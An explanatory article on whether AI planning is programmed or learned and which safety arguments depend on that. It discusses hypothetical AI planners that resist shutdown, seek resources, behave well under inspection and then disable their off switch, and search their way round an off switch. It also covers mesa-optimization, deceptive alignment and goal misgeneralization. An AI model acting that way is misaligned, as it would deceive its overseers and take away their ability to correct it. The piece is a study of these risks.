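# Does it matter for AI safety whether planning is built in or learned?

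## What does it mean for planning to be built in or learned?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. A chess program that works through thousands of continuations before it moves is planning, and its planning is built in because engineers wrote the procedure. Planning is learned if a neural network (a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output) develops it while being trained to do well at a task, without engineers writing such a procedure. Researchers have found evidence of learned planning inside a few neural networks.

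The difference interests AI safety researchers because several well-known arguments about dangerous AI concern systems that search for ways to reach a goal, and some of these arguments apply only when training produced the search and nobody chose its goal directly. The difference also has a practical effect, because engineers can read a search they wrote, but if they suspect that a trained network contains one, they have to find it first. The two labels are crude, though, because planning has several parts, and engineers often supply some of them and leave training to produce the rest.

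### One small puzzle, solved twice

For example, a robot could be on a board with three rows and three columns. It starts on the left square of the middle row, and its goal is the right square of the same row. Walls fill the centre square and the square above it. Each turn, the robot tries to move one square up, down, left or right, and it stays put if it hits a wall or the edge. It should reach the goal in as few moves as possible. The shortest route is down, right, right, up.

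A programmer can solve this in a few lines of code. The program lists all 256 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4) sequences of four moves, works out where each would leave the robot, and keeps the one that ends on the goal. Then it plays the first move of that sequence, down. Generating several candidates, comparing them by some measure and keeping the best is called search. The code that works out where the robot lands is the world model, the component that predicts the result of an action. Here the programmer wrote the world model, but it can also be a trained network. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly describes planning with a world model as scoring candidate actions by "imagined rollouts", which are simulated runs of what would happen next.

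Listing every sequence of moves quickly becomes impractical as puzzles get longer. A puzzle that takes twenty moves has about 1.1 trillion sequences, so real programs need shortcuts. A heuristic suggests or scores options without working out their consequences. "Move towards the goal" is a simple one, but on this board it sends the robot into the wall. A value function estimates how good a situation is in the long run. If it counts the moves still to go, the lower left corner has a value of three and the upper left corner five, since from there the robot has to come back. A program with those two numbers can look one move ahead instead of four, compare the corners and go down.

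The second solution is to train a network by reinforcement learning. The network receives a picture of the board and outputs four probabilities, one for each move. It plays many random boards, and we give a reward whenever the robot reaches the goal and adjust the weights to make the moves that led to reward more likely. The reward is the training objective. The result is a policy, a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. Given the board above, the trained network might assign "down" a probability of 97 per cent.

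In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) ran nearly this experiment on 32-by-32 grids with randomly placed obstacles. After ten million training steps, a plain convolutional network (the standard type for images) solved 90 per cent of the grids, and their own design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), solved 99 per cent.

Neither score is enough to tell how the network chooses its moves. It might use many heuristics, such as "if there is a wall ahead and an open row below, go down". Or its layers might trace a route by marking the goal, then the squares next to it, then their neighbours, until the marks reach the robot. Both methods produce "down" on this board, but only the second involves working out a route.

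Researchers disagree about whether that matters for the word "planning". Guez and colleagues considered a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and chose to judge it by its behaviour. They looked for three signs: success on new layouts, learning from little data, and better play with more computing time. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) go by the inner workings. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, they coined "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. They point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) turned this second view into a checklist. A system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting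 their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. It needs no separate world model, as long as it makes the predictions somehow. For safety the checklist is the better guide, because a stock of heuristics and a search can choose the same moves on every familiar board but different moves on a strange one.

### One move by AlphaZero

Real planners combine built-in and learned parts. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Engineers wrote its search and gave it the rules of the game. A network learned the rest by playing against itself. For any position, the network returns a probability for each move and a number for the expected result.

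The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree with the current position as the root and moves as the branches. For every move a from a position s, it stores a visit count N, an average value Q and the network's initial probability P. To choose a move, it makes many passes through this tree, called simulations, each with four steps.

The first is to select. Starting at the root, the program picks a move, then a reply, then a reply to that, until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built. At each position it takes the move with the highest score. The formula that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give for the score comes down to

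$$\text{score} = Q + C \times P \times \frac{\sqrt{T}}{N+1}$$

T counts the visits to all moves from that position. C grows with T, but only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 simulations, so the choice of move depends mostly on the rest of the formula. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with each visit to the move.

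In an invented example, values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and 100 simulations have gone through the root. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.50. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.55. The bonus is about 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B. Adding the bonus to the average gives 0.59 for A and 0.80 for B, so the next simulation goes to B.

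Next the program expands the tree by adding the new position it has reached, and evaluates that position with the network. If the game is over, it uses the result under the rules instead. It then backs the evaluation up along the path, adding one visit to each move and updating the move's average. Suppose the new position is worth only 0.25 to the player choosing between A and B. B's average drops from 0.55 to (4 × 0.55 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.49, which makes B less attractive next time.

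The program chooses a move after a fixed number of simulations, which Silver and colleagues set at 800 in training. In match play, it picks the move with the most visits at the root of the search tree. A move's average score can be high by chance after a few visits, but the search visits a move hundreds of times only if it keeps scoring well.

The network's two outputs keep the tree small. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the move probabilities limit how broad the tree gets and the value estimate limits how deep it has to go. With this smaller search, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program with an evaluation largely designed by hand, even though AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

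The search also shapes the network. In training, Silver and colleagues adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the search's visit counts and its value estimate came closer to the final result of the game. AlphaZero's heuristics are therefore learned, partly from the results of a programmed search.

MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser and colleagues, keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the game rules inside it with a learned model. AlphaZero used those rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns the current observation into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value. MuZero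 still receives the legal moves for the actual board position, but not for the positions it reaches in the search, and training does not require hidden states to resemble a board. It nevertheless matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

### Who supplies which part

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) removes the programmed search but keeps the learned world model. Before each real move, the agent (the system that acts) takes 19 imaginary steps in the world model. At each step, it chooses an action to try and decides whether to jump back to the present situation. Engineers fixed the number of steps and forced a jump back after five imaginary moves in a row. The agent had to learn which moves to try, when to give up on a line of moves, and how to use the results to choose a real move, from training that rewarded only the real moves.

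Chung and colleagues tested Thinker on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make a level unsolvable. After 50 million frames of training, Thinker solved about 95 per cent of levels, compared with 57 per cent for the same learning algorithm without the world model. The procedure it learned differed from tree search. For instance, it jumped back when an imagined sequence of moves reached a dead end. The engineers helped it by providing running summaries of its imaginary runs, such as the average and best return so far. When they removed both these summaries and the agent's memory, it failed to learn to plan.

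The DRC starts with less built in. Its core is a stack of layers with memory, laid out like the board, which runs several times before each move. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a network with D layers and N repeats has D times N layers of computation in sequence for each action, which comes to nine in the usual version. Engineers gave it time to compute but no separate component for predicting or comparing anything, yet Bush and colleagues found plans inside a trained DRC. The DRC also outputs a value estimate, which the training algorithm uses to steady its updates, but the policy output alone determines the move.

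A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers (its chain of thought) fits the distinction between built-in and learned planning less neatly. Nobody programmed it to list options and compare them. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned its reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning and that corrects itself partway through. When such a model proposes an approach, finds a fault and tries another, it is using a procedure it learned in training, and part of that procedure is readable in its chain of thought. Engineers can also put a programmed search around a language model, which would change the first column of the model's row in the table below.

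| System | Search procedure | World model | Evaluation | Candidate moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner (Stockfish, 2016) | Engineers | Engineers: rules of chess | Engineers, with some automatic tuning | Engineers: legal moves, ordered by handwritten heuristics |
| AlphaZero | Engineers: tree search | Engineers: rules of the game | Learned; rules score finished games | Legal moves from the rules, ranked by learned probabilities |
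| MuZero | Engineers: tree search | Learned | Learned | Learned; legal moves supplied for the real position only |
| Thinker | Learned, within a fixed budget of steps | Learned, but engineers connected it for planning | Learned estimates, summarised by engineers' formulas | Learned |
| DRC | None supplied; any search is learned | None supplied; any model is learned | Learned | Learned |
| Language model writing out its reasoning | None supplied; any search is learned | None supplied; any model is learned | Learned | Learned |

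If "built in" refers to the search procedure, MuZero's planning is built in, while Thinker's and the DRC's is learned. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) instead classes MuZero and Thinker as explicit planners and the DRC as an implicit one, because the first two run their plans through a separate world model, where an observer can usually follow them. Both groupings are reasonable, but the first is based on whether people designed the search or the agent learned it, and the second on whether an observer can follow the plans.

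Built-in and learned planning can involve much the same computation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, whose designers arranged its layers to carry out a tree search. They suggest that a sufficiently flexible network without that arrangement could learn a similar algorithm. Having a world model doesn't guarantee planning either. *World Models* also describes systems that use one only during training, as a simulated environment for practising a policy that later reacts without planning.

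A planner with a built-in search can rank its plans by a measure that no engineer wrote. Engineers wrote AlphaZero's training objective, which counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1. But few of the move sequences it searches reach the end of the game, and when they don't, the search compares moves using the network's learned estimate of the outcome. The measure a trained system itself uses to compare plans is called its inner objective, and it may differ from the training objective.

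### Looking for a plan inside a network

Researchers can tell from the code that a search takes place in the top rows of the table, but they depend on two tools for the bottom rows.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one chosen piece of information from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. To probe the network from the grid puzzle, a researcher runs it on thousands of boards, records the activations, and notes for each board whether the robot later stepped on the lower left corner. She then trains the probe to predict that fact from the activations alone, without altering the network, and tests it on new boards. Usually the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If it predicts well, the information is present in the activations. But Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the network may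 not use this information, because the probe is trained separately and its success isn't tied to the network's output. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and no later layer may use it. The probe may also be working out the answer itself. The positions of the walls determine the route, so a powerful enough probe could solve the maze from a copy of the board. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by training the same kind of probe on the raw board and checking how much worse it did. Even if a probe passes this check, the network may not use the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical information from a language model's activations and found that removing information a probe could read easily did not always do much harm.

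A causal intervention tests whether a network uses the information a probe has found, by changing the network's activations or weights and checking whether its behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this with activations. A researcher can remove the direction the probe found by subtracting the activations' component along it. She can patch, which means replacing that part of the activations with the same part from a run on a different input. Or she can steer, by adding a chosen direction. In the grid puzzle, she might take a board on which the best route starts upwards, copy the part of the activations that seems to encode the route, and insert it while the network processes the original board. If the robot now goes up, into the dead end, the network was using what the probe had read. If the robot's behaviour doesn't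 change, the network may still use that information, because it may also hold it elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that a change can work through unintended pathways, so a successful intervention is evidence of influence but doesn't explain the whole mechanism. It also doesn't establish planning by itself. A network could store a route that it produced by reflex and then follow it, which would satisfy two of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set. To test the third, evaluation, researchers have to track the route as it forms and see whether the network replaces a bad route with a better one before the robot moves.

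## Which arguments for risk depend on where the planning comes from?

Researchers have several arguments for worrying about AI systems that plan, and they often make them about networks that have learned to search. To test whether an argument depends on the learning, one can list its premises, replace "learned search" with "programmed search", and check whether the premises could still be true. If they could, the argument applies equally to a system whose engineers wrote the search. Some of the arguments also apply to systems that don't search at all.

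### Seeking resources and resisting correction

The best-known argument concerns a strong planner with a wrong objective:

1. The system is good at finding actions that lead to outcomes its objective ranks highly.
2. Its objective differs from what people want.
3. Under most objectives, a system gets better results if it stays switched on and controls more resources.
4. Therefore the system will tend to acquire resources and resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.

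Suppose a company gives a planner the objective of delivering as many parcels as possible. If the planner's world model includes its own off switch, it will predict fewer deliveries after someone presses the switch, so it will give a low score to any plan in which that happens. This is true whether engineers wrote the search or training produced it, but it depends on what the world model includes. AlphaZero's search can't include plans to protect its power supply, because the rules of chess don't include one.

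The claim about most objectives needs the most support. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version that covers both planning algorithms and reinforcement learning. Turner and others had already shown that, for most reward functions, the optimal policy keeps many options available. The newer result doesn't require the agent's policy to be close to optimal.

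In their simplest example, Pac-Man dies if he goes left, where a ghost is waiting, and can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows what three kinds of agent do under each of the six possible orders.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Agent that picks the best outcome | Agent that picks the worst outcome | Agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 |
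|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | Survives | Even odds |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | Survives | Even odds |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives | Survives | Even odds |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survives | Survives | Even odds |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives | Dies | Survives |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survives | Dies | Survives |

The agent that picks the best outcome survives in four of the six rows, and so does the agent that picks the worst. The agent with the threshold is never more likely to die than to survive. The results favor survival because two of the three outcomes are open to an agent that survives, and the third is death.

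The general theorem relies on the same kind of counting. Let θ stand for the agent's settings (here, the three values), A for the smaller set of outcomes (death) and B for the larger set (cherry and apple). The agent is n-retargetable from A to B if, for every setting that makes it favour A, there are n ways of swapping the values around that make it favour B instead. Each swapped setting has to be one that the agent could receive, and no swapped setting may turn up twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any θ,

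$$\text{number favouring } B \;\ge\; n \times \text{number favouring } A$$

because every setting that favours A comes with n settings of its own that favour B. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, and the agent that picks the best outcome has four settings on one side and two on the other. Turner and Tadepalli show that the condition holds for any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, provided that B contains n copies of A.

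An agent that always goes left, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable, and neither is an incompetent one. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the early reinforcement learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards for items could send it elsewhere. Suppose another algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword. Its agent may stay in the first room if the key there earns more than the sword, but it will leave if the designers swap the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training and planning algorithms will generally be easier to retarget in this way.

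The settings also have to concern final outcomes rather than single actions. Suppose an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it first climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible moves. If it has a separate value for each move, it will choose one of the other four under most settings, and die. If it instead has values for what it sees a thousand steps later, it will climb down under most settings, because it can reach far more of those later scenes if it survives.

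The theorem fits a programmed planner more directly than a learned one. In a programmed planner, θ can be the objective that engineers type in and the search acts on. In a trained network, θ is the reward function used in training, and the theorem describes the training process and its product together. To conclude that the network will seek power in pursuit of its own goal, Turner and Tadepalli must also assume that different rewards would train different internal goals into the agent, which they label speculation.

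The theorem is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. "Most" refers to a count of rearranged settings, and developers don't choose objectives by shuffling values at random, so the count doesn't give the probability that a particular company's planner will resist shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove anyone will build power-seeking AI, and add that self-preservation can be harmless, as in a mapmaking robot that people want to keep running.

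### An objective that nobody chose

The second well-known argument, about mesa-optimizers, concerns how a system gets its objective. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a trained network that searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call the learning algorithm the base optimizer because it searches for weights that score well on the training objective. AlphaZero's tree search doesn't make it a mesa-optimizer, because engineers built that search in.

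Hubinger and colleagues separate two ways for an objective to go wrong. The training objective may fail to capture what the programmers intended, which is the outer alignment problem. The inner objective may also differ from the training objective, which is the inner alignment problem. The argument for expecting such a difference is:

1. Training favours networks that score well on the training objective in the training situations.
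2. The resulting network searches, and it compares plans by an objective that arose in training.
3. Several objectives can produce equally good scores in those situations but conflict in new ones.
4. Therefore the network may work competently towards something other than the training objective when its situation changes.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so the agent could learn the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things and earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that had learned to reach red things would go to those objects instead of the door. They also compare training with evolution, which selected human brains for spreading genes but left people with goals of their own, so that some decide not to have children. They offer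 this comparison only as an evocative analogy.

The argument requires a learned objective, but the search can be programmed. If engineers write both the search and a rule that a plan succeeds when it ends at a door, no objective arises in training and the argument fails. They may still have written the wrong rule, but that is an outer alignment problem. If they instead write the search and train a network to score the plans, as in AlphaZero and MuZero, the argument can apply. A network trained only on red doors may give high scores to plans that end at other red objects, and the search will pick those plans.

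A reader made the same point under the online version of the paper, asking why the search had to be learned if the risk came from the objective. Vlad Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, replied that programmers who write the search have more control over the learned objective (*All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, AI Alignment Forum). They can train it directly towards a goal they want, or force it to take a certain form. If the search is learned as well, they don't know which weights represent the objective. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that this made sense.

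In the maze, the engineers could show the scoring network thousands of labelled pictures of blue doors and red boxes and check its scores without letting the agent move, but they would first have to think of including blue doors. Mikulik conceded that a system with a programmed search might still learn an objective that is badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. His reply also assumed that the learned parts don't develop a search of their own. So programming the search makes a mismatch easier to find and correct, but doesn't prevent one.

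Hubinger and colleagues have a separate worry that does depend on the search being learned. Training might produce a powerful search in a system whose programmers never intended one, and the system might then take extreme actions outside its intended scope. How likely this is depends on the task and the architecture. Engineers who build in a search know it is there and can limit it, as AlphaZero's designers did by fixing the number of simulations for each move. An engineer who thinks a network only applies heuristics has no reason to set such a limit.

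### Plans that overseers can't read

A planner with a wrong objective might also hide it. Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a mesa-optimizer that understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to another end. The argument can be put as follows:

1. The system has an objective that its developers would change if they noticed it.
2. The system can predict this, and it finds that behaving well under observation serves its objective.
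3. Its overseers can't read the planning that leads it to this conclusion.
4. Therefore its good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

A programmed search can satisfy the first two premises. If the parcel planner's world model includes its engineers and their inspections, the highest-scoring plan may be to behave well until the inspection ends and then disable the off switch. But the program can save every plan it considers, along with its score. An engineer who reads that record will find this plan near the top, so the argument fails at the third premise.

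How much an overseer can learn from a planner's search record depends on what the record contains. A chess program's record lists moves and positions that any player can follow. MuZero's record also lists moves, but it has hidden states instead of positions, so an overseer can see which moves MuZero is evaluating but not what it predicts will happen. Records can also be too long to read. AlphaZero examines so many positions that an overseer would need software to search them, and someone would have to decide in advance what that software should look for.

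A learned search isn't always hidden. A language model that learned to compare approaches in its chain of thought writes down some of the comparison, though it may do the rest in its activations. The argument about hidden plans therefore depends on whether people can read the planning, and where the search came from is only a rough guide to that. For this purpose, Chung, Niekum and Krueger's division into explicit and implicit planners is more useful than a division into built-in and learned ones.

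Whether planning is learned or programmed affects what a deceptive planner would have reason to mislead. In the case Hubinger and colleagues describe, a system with a learned objective might perform well in training so that training doesn't change that objective. Training can't change an objective that engineers wrote in code. The engineers would have to edit it, so a programmed planner would have a reason to mislead them but not the training process.

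### Searching afresh or reusing past solutions

Another argument about safety divides systems by how they arrive at an answer. A direct optimizer works out a response when it meets a situation. An amortised optimizer learns from many past situations and their solutions, and then produces an answer to a new one without searching. The name comes from accounting, because the system pays for the solutions in training and spreads the cost over every later use. In symbols, a direct optimizer facing situation s computes

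$$a^* = \arg\max_a J(a, s)$$

which means that it looks for the action a with the highest score J. An amortised optimizer instead adjusts the weights φ of a network f during training,

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_\phi(s), a^*\big)\right]$$

so that the average error L between the network's answers and known good answers is as small as possible. When it acts, it only evaluates f. In the grid puzzle, the program that lists 256 sequences of moves is a direct optimizer. A network trained on thousands of solved boards may be an amortised one.

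The safety case for amortised systems is that they should stay closer to what they have done before. Given enough computing time, a direct optimizer can find an action unlike any it has taken. A chess program with tree search can begin improving from the rules alone, while an amortised player would have to see millions of games. More computing power makes an amortised system a better model of the solutions in its data, which should make it safer if those solutions are safe. Sudden jumps in ability are also less likely. Developers can influence an amortised system's behaviour through the choice of data as well as the objective, whereas a pure direct optimizer's behaviour depends almost entirely on the objective.

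A system that searches is a direct optimizer, whether its search was programmed or learned. AlphaZero combines direct optimization with the kind that doesn't search, because its network learns from past searches and then guides new ones.

The argument that amortised systems are safer dates from around 2022 and rests partly on a claim about architecture. Training such a system might produce a direct optimizer inside it, which would remove the safety advantage. The reply was that this would be hard in most networks of the time, because they pass each input once through a fixed number of layers, with no loops or branching, while a powerful search needs many repeated steps.

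That still fairly describes a single pass through a language model, but today's models reason at length before they act. A model makes one pass for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. If a model has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it can run up to a million layers of computation in sequence before it answers, compared with 100 if it answers at once. It can also branch by writing down several options, abandoning one and returning to another. The fixed size of each pass therefore limits how much searching the model can do between one token and the next, but it doesn't limit the whole system in the same way.

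Such a model belongs to both categories. Its procedure is amortised in the sense that it learned habits in training, such as checking an answer or trying another method. When it applies those habits to an unfamiliar problem, it searches for a solution directly, and the longer it works, the further it can get from past solutions. The old limit still helps overseers, because a very long search has to go partly through text, which they can read. In a standard language model, the final result of one pass reaches the early layers of the next only as a written token.

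### A wrong goal with no search demonstrated

Even without a search, staying close to past behaviour isn't always safe. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns any points. Each training run took only about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so the agents are very small by today's standards.

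Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent had no memory and saw one screen at a time, so it chose each move in a single pass through its network. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

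An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the raw scores are misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with the same amount of training, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

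More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Both remedies depend on developers knowing which two goals the training levels do not separate.

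A further experiment in the same game shows that a plausible inner objective may not be the one that drives an agent's behavior. Like the DRC, the agent had a value estimate that helped in training but didn't choose its moves. This estimate was highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to it, so a researcher who read only that output might conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, because its policy had learned to go right. A programmed search that used the same estimate to compare plans would probably have stopped at the wall, so the same training would have led to a different wrong goal.

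Another of their games produced something like the hoarding that the power-seeking argument predicts. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

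Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. Their formal definition refers only to behaviour. It compares two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is pursuing some goal. In the second, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule from what it sees to what it does. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. They tested this on scripted paths through a grid, using a calculation that didn't require knowing how the agent chose its steps. For paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, the calculated probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, it was 0.0674.

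In another exchange, Shah objected to Mikulik that it shouldn't matter whether the agent searches, because the argument for risk needs only abilities that generalise and an objective that doesn't. Tom Everitt, who also works on AI safety, reached a similar view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it is right to treat a system as having goals whenever doing so predicts its behaviour. For example, it is useful to say that a tree grows as if it were trying to catch sunlight, even though the tree computes nothing of the kind. Everitt added that an inner objective may predict behaviour badly. A planner with a learned world model may aim at high reward, but if that model is badly wrong in a new environment, the planner's actions there won't achieve it.

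Mikulik accepted much of this, agreeing that talk of mesa-optimization was too specific for the practical worry and that the claim worth keeping was that a system's own goals may differ from its reward. But he defended examining a system's internals. If researchers know that a system makes decisions by evaluating some quantity, they can predict where that description will fail, such as where the evaluation no longer connects properly to the rest of the system, for example because of a bad world model. If they know only that the system has behaved as if it had a goal, they can't tell why it did or when it will stop. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for them.

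The CoinRun results partly support both sides. The researchers could tell from the agent's behaviour that it was pursuing the wrong goal, while the most obvious internal number suggested a different goal. But on the training levels, going right, reaching the wall and getting the coin all looked the same, and the researchers could separate them only because they thought to move the coin and open the wall.

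Search can also let a system get past an obstacle it hasn't practised on. Suppose a locked gate blocks a CoinRun level, and the lever that opens it is back at the far left. An agent with only a habit of running right will keep running into the gate. A planner with the goal of reaching the right-hand end, and a world model that includes levers, can turn round and pull the lever even if it has never been rewarded for going left. Both a programmed planner and a learned one could do this. An off switch is a similar obstacle, and a system that can search could find a way round it without practice.

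## When does training produce a planner, and does building one in prevent it?

Training will produce a search inside a network only if search improves the network's score more than further heuristics would. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions under which they expected this to happen. They argued from theory because they thought learned search would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then.

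Training need not produce a search when a few simple rules are enough, as they are for perfect play in tic-tac-toe. But chess branches so quickly that most positions in a game are new, and a player has to work out what to do in each. Hubinger and colleagues noted that the best chess programs of the time searched as they played, and guessed that a network trained to play well without a programmed search would have to learn something like a tree search.

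### Why variety favours search

Their main argument treats choosing a policy as narrowing down possibilities and measures that work in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining policies, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training can do this work in advance by tuning heuristics, or the network can do it by searching when it acts. Heuristics have to cover every situation the network might meet, whereas a search only has to deal with the current one.

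Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a toy model. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, and each needs a policy of its own. Training can do P bits of work in total. If it produces a search that does x bits of work in each situation, building that search uses up f(x) of the P bits. The remaining bits go into heuristics, and each of the N situations gets an equal share. Training then settles on the x that gives the highest total per situation:

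$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P$$

The paper doesn't specify f. As an example, suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², so that each extra bit of search takes more to produce than the last.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with the best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 102.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 55 |
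| 64 | 31.6 | 15.6 | 31.6 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 1 | 31.6 |

With 10 kinds of situation, a 5-bit search uses 25 bits of training. That takes 2.5 bits from the heuristics for each situation and adds 5, so search hardly matters. With 1,000 kinds, training only heuristics would provide one bit for each. The formula gives an optimal x of 500, but the available training limits x to 31.6 (the square root of 1,000), so all of the training goes into search.

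The model exaggerates the advantage of search in at least two ways. First, it assumes that the situations have nothing in common, but in chess a heuristic such as "keep the king protected" helps in a huge number of positions. Second, my choice of f lets training build a search a little at a time, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that training improves a network in small steps, and that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. If the first useful bit of search required 500 bits of preparation, so that f(x) were 500 + x², the best network would have no search until there were 45 kinds of situation.

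### Simplicity, memory and time

Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be shorter than the list of instructions it replaces. Suppose a network has to output the path through one long, complicated maze. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to store than every turn of that path. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it has seen only one.

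Memory also helps a network learn to plan. A recurrent network, which feeds some of its activations back in at the next step, can store intermediate results and continue a calculation for longer. The DRC has memory and also repeats its computation before each move, so one would expect it to develop a search. A penalty on running time makes search less likely, because it favors heuristics worked out in advance during training. A network that stored a separate answer for every input could not search.

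Training a network to predict people could also produce a planner. People plan, so the network may develop planning machinery that it can also use for other purposes. Hubinger and colleagues think this could happen whenever people produced the training data, as with language models.

These conditions suggest training many narrow systems instead of one general one as a precaution. Leading developers have mostly done the opposite, training single models on a very wide range of tasks.

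### Is an inner search worth its cost?

Some AI safety researchers reject the argument from simplicity because, they say, it describes how people write programs. A programmer's time is scarcer than computing time, so she writes a short program that tries many options. When training a network, by contrast, engineers fix the number of layers and weights beforehand. A network with 50 layers takes 50 steps in sequence whether it searches or not, and a shorter method doesn't make it smaller. But searching uses up steps that could have gone into better heuristics. In the grid puzzle, testing all 256 sequences means predicting 1,024 moves, and a decent heuristic for walls needs far less computation.

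The toy model can include this objection as a limit on x, which Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote. If the network only has time for 3 bits of search, the total for 1,000 kinds of situation drops from 31.6 to about 4. That is still better than 1, but the planner is much weaker.

Defenders of the argument reply that a network could combine search with heuristics. It could use heuristics to pick two or three promising options and search only those, much as AlphaZero's network narrows its tree. They also point out that people solve hard problems while considering perhaps a few dozen possibilities, because they break problems into parts and use analogies. On their view, search is a general ability to take in a new problem and return a solution. The sceptics find this definition too broad, since it would also cover a formula that computes the answer without considering any alternatives.

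If search requires comparing candidates, the objection makes a large search within a single pass through a network unlikely. It doesn't rule out a small one, and it is much weaker for a model that can write thousands of words of reasoning before it acts.

### What an agent must learn to reach many goals

Planning also requires some way to predict the results of actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent can't reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals without learning a world model.

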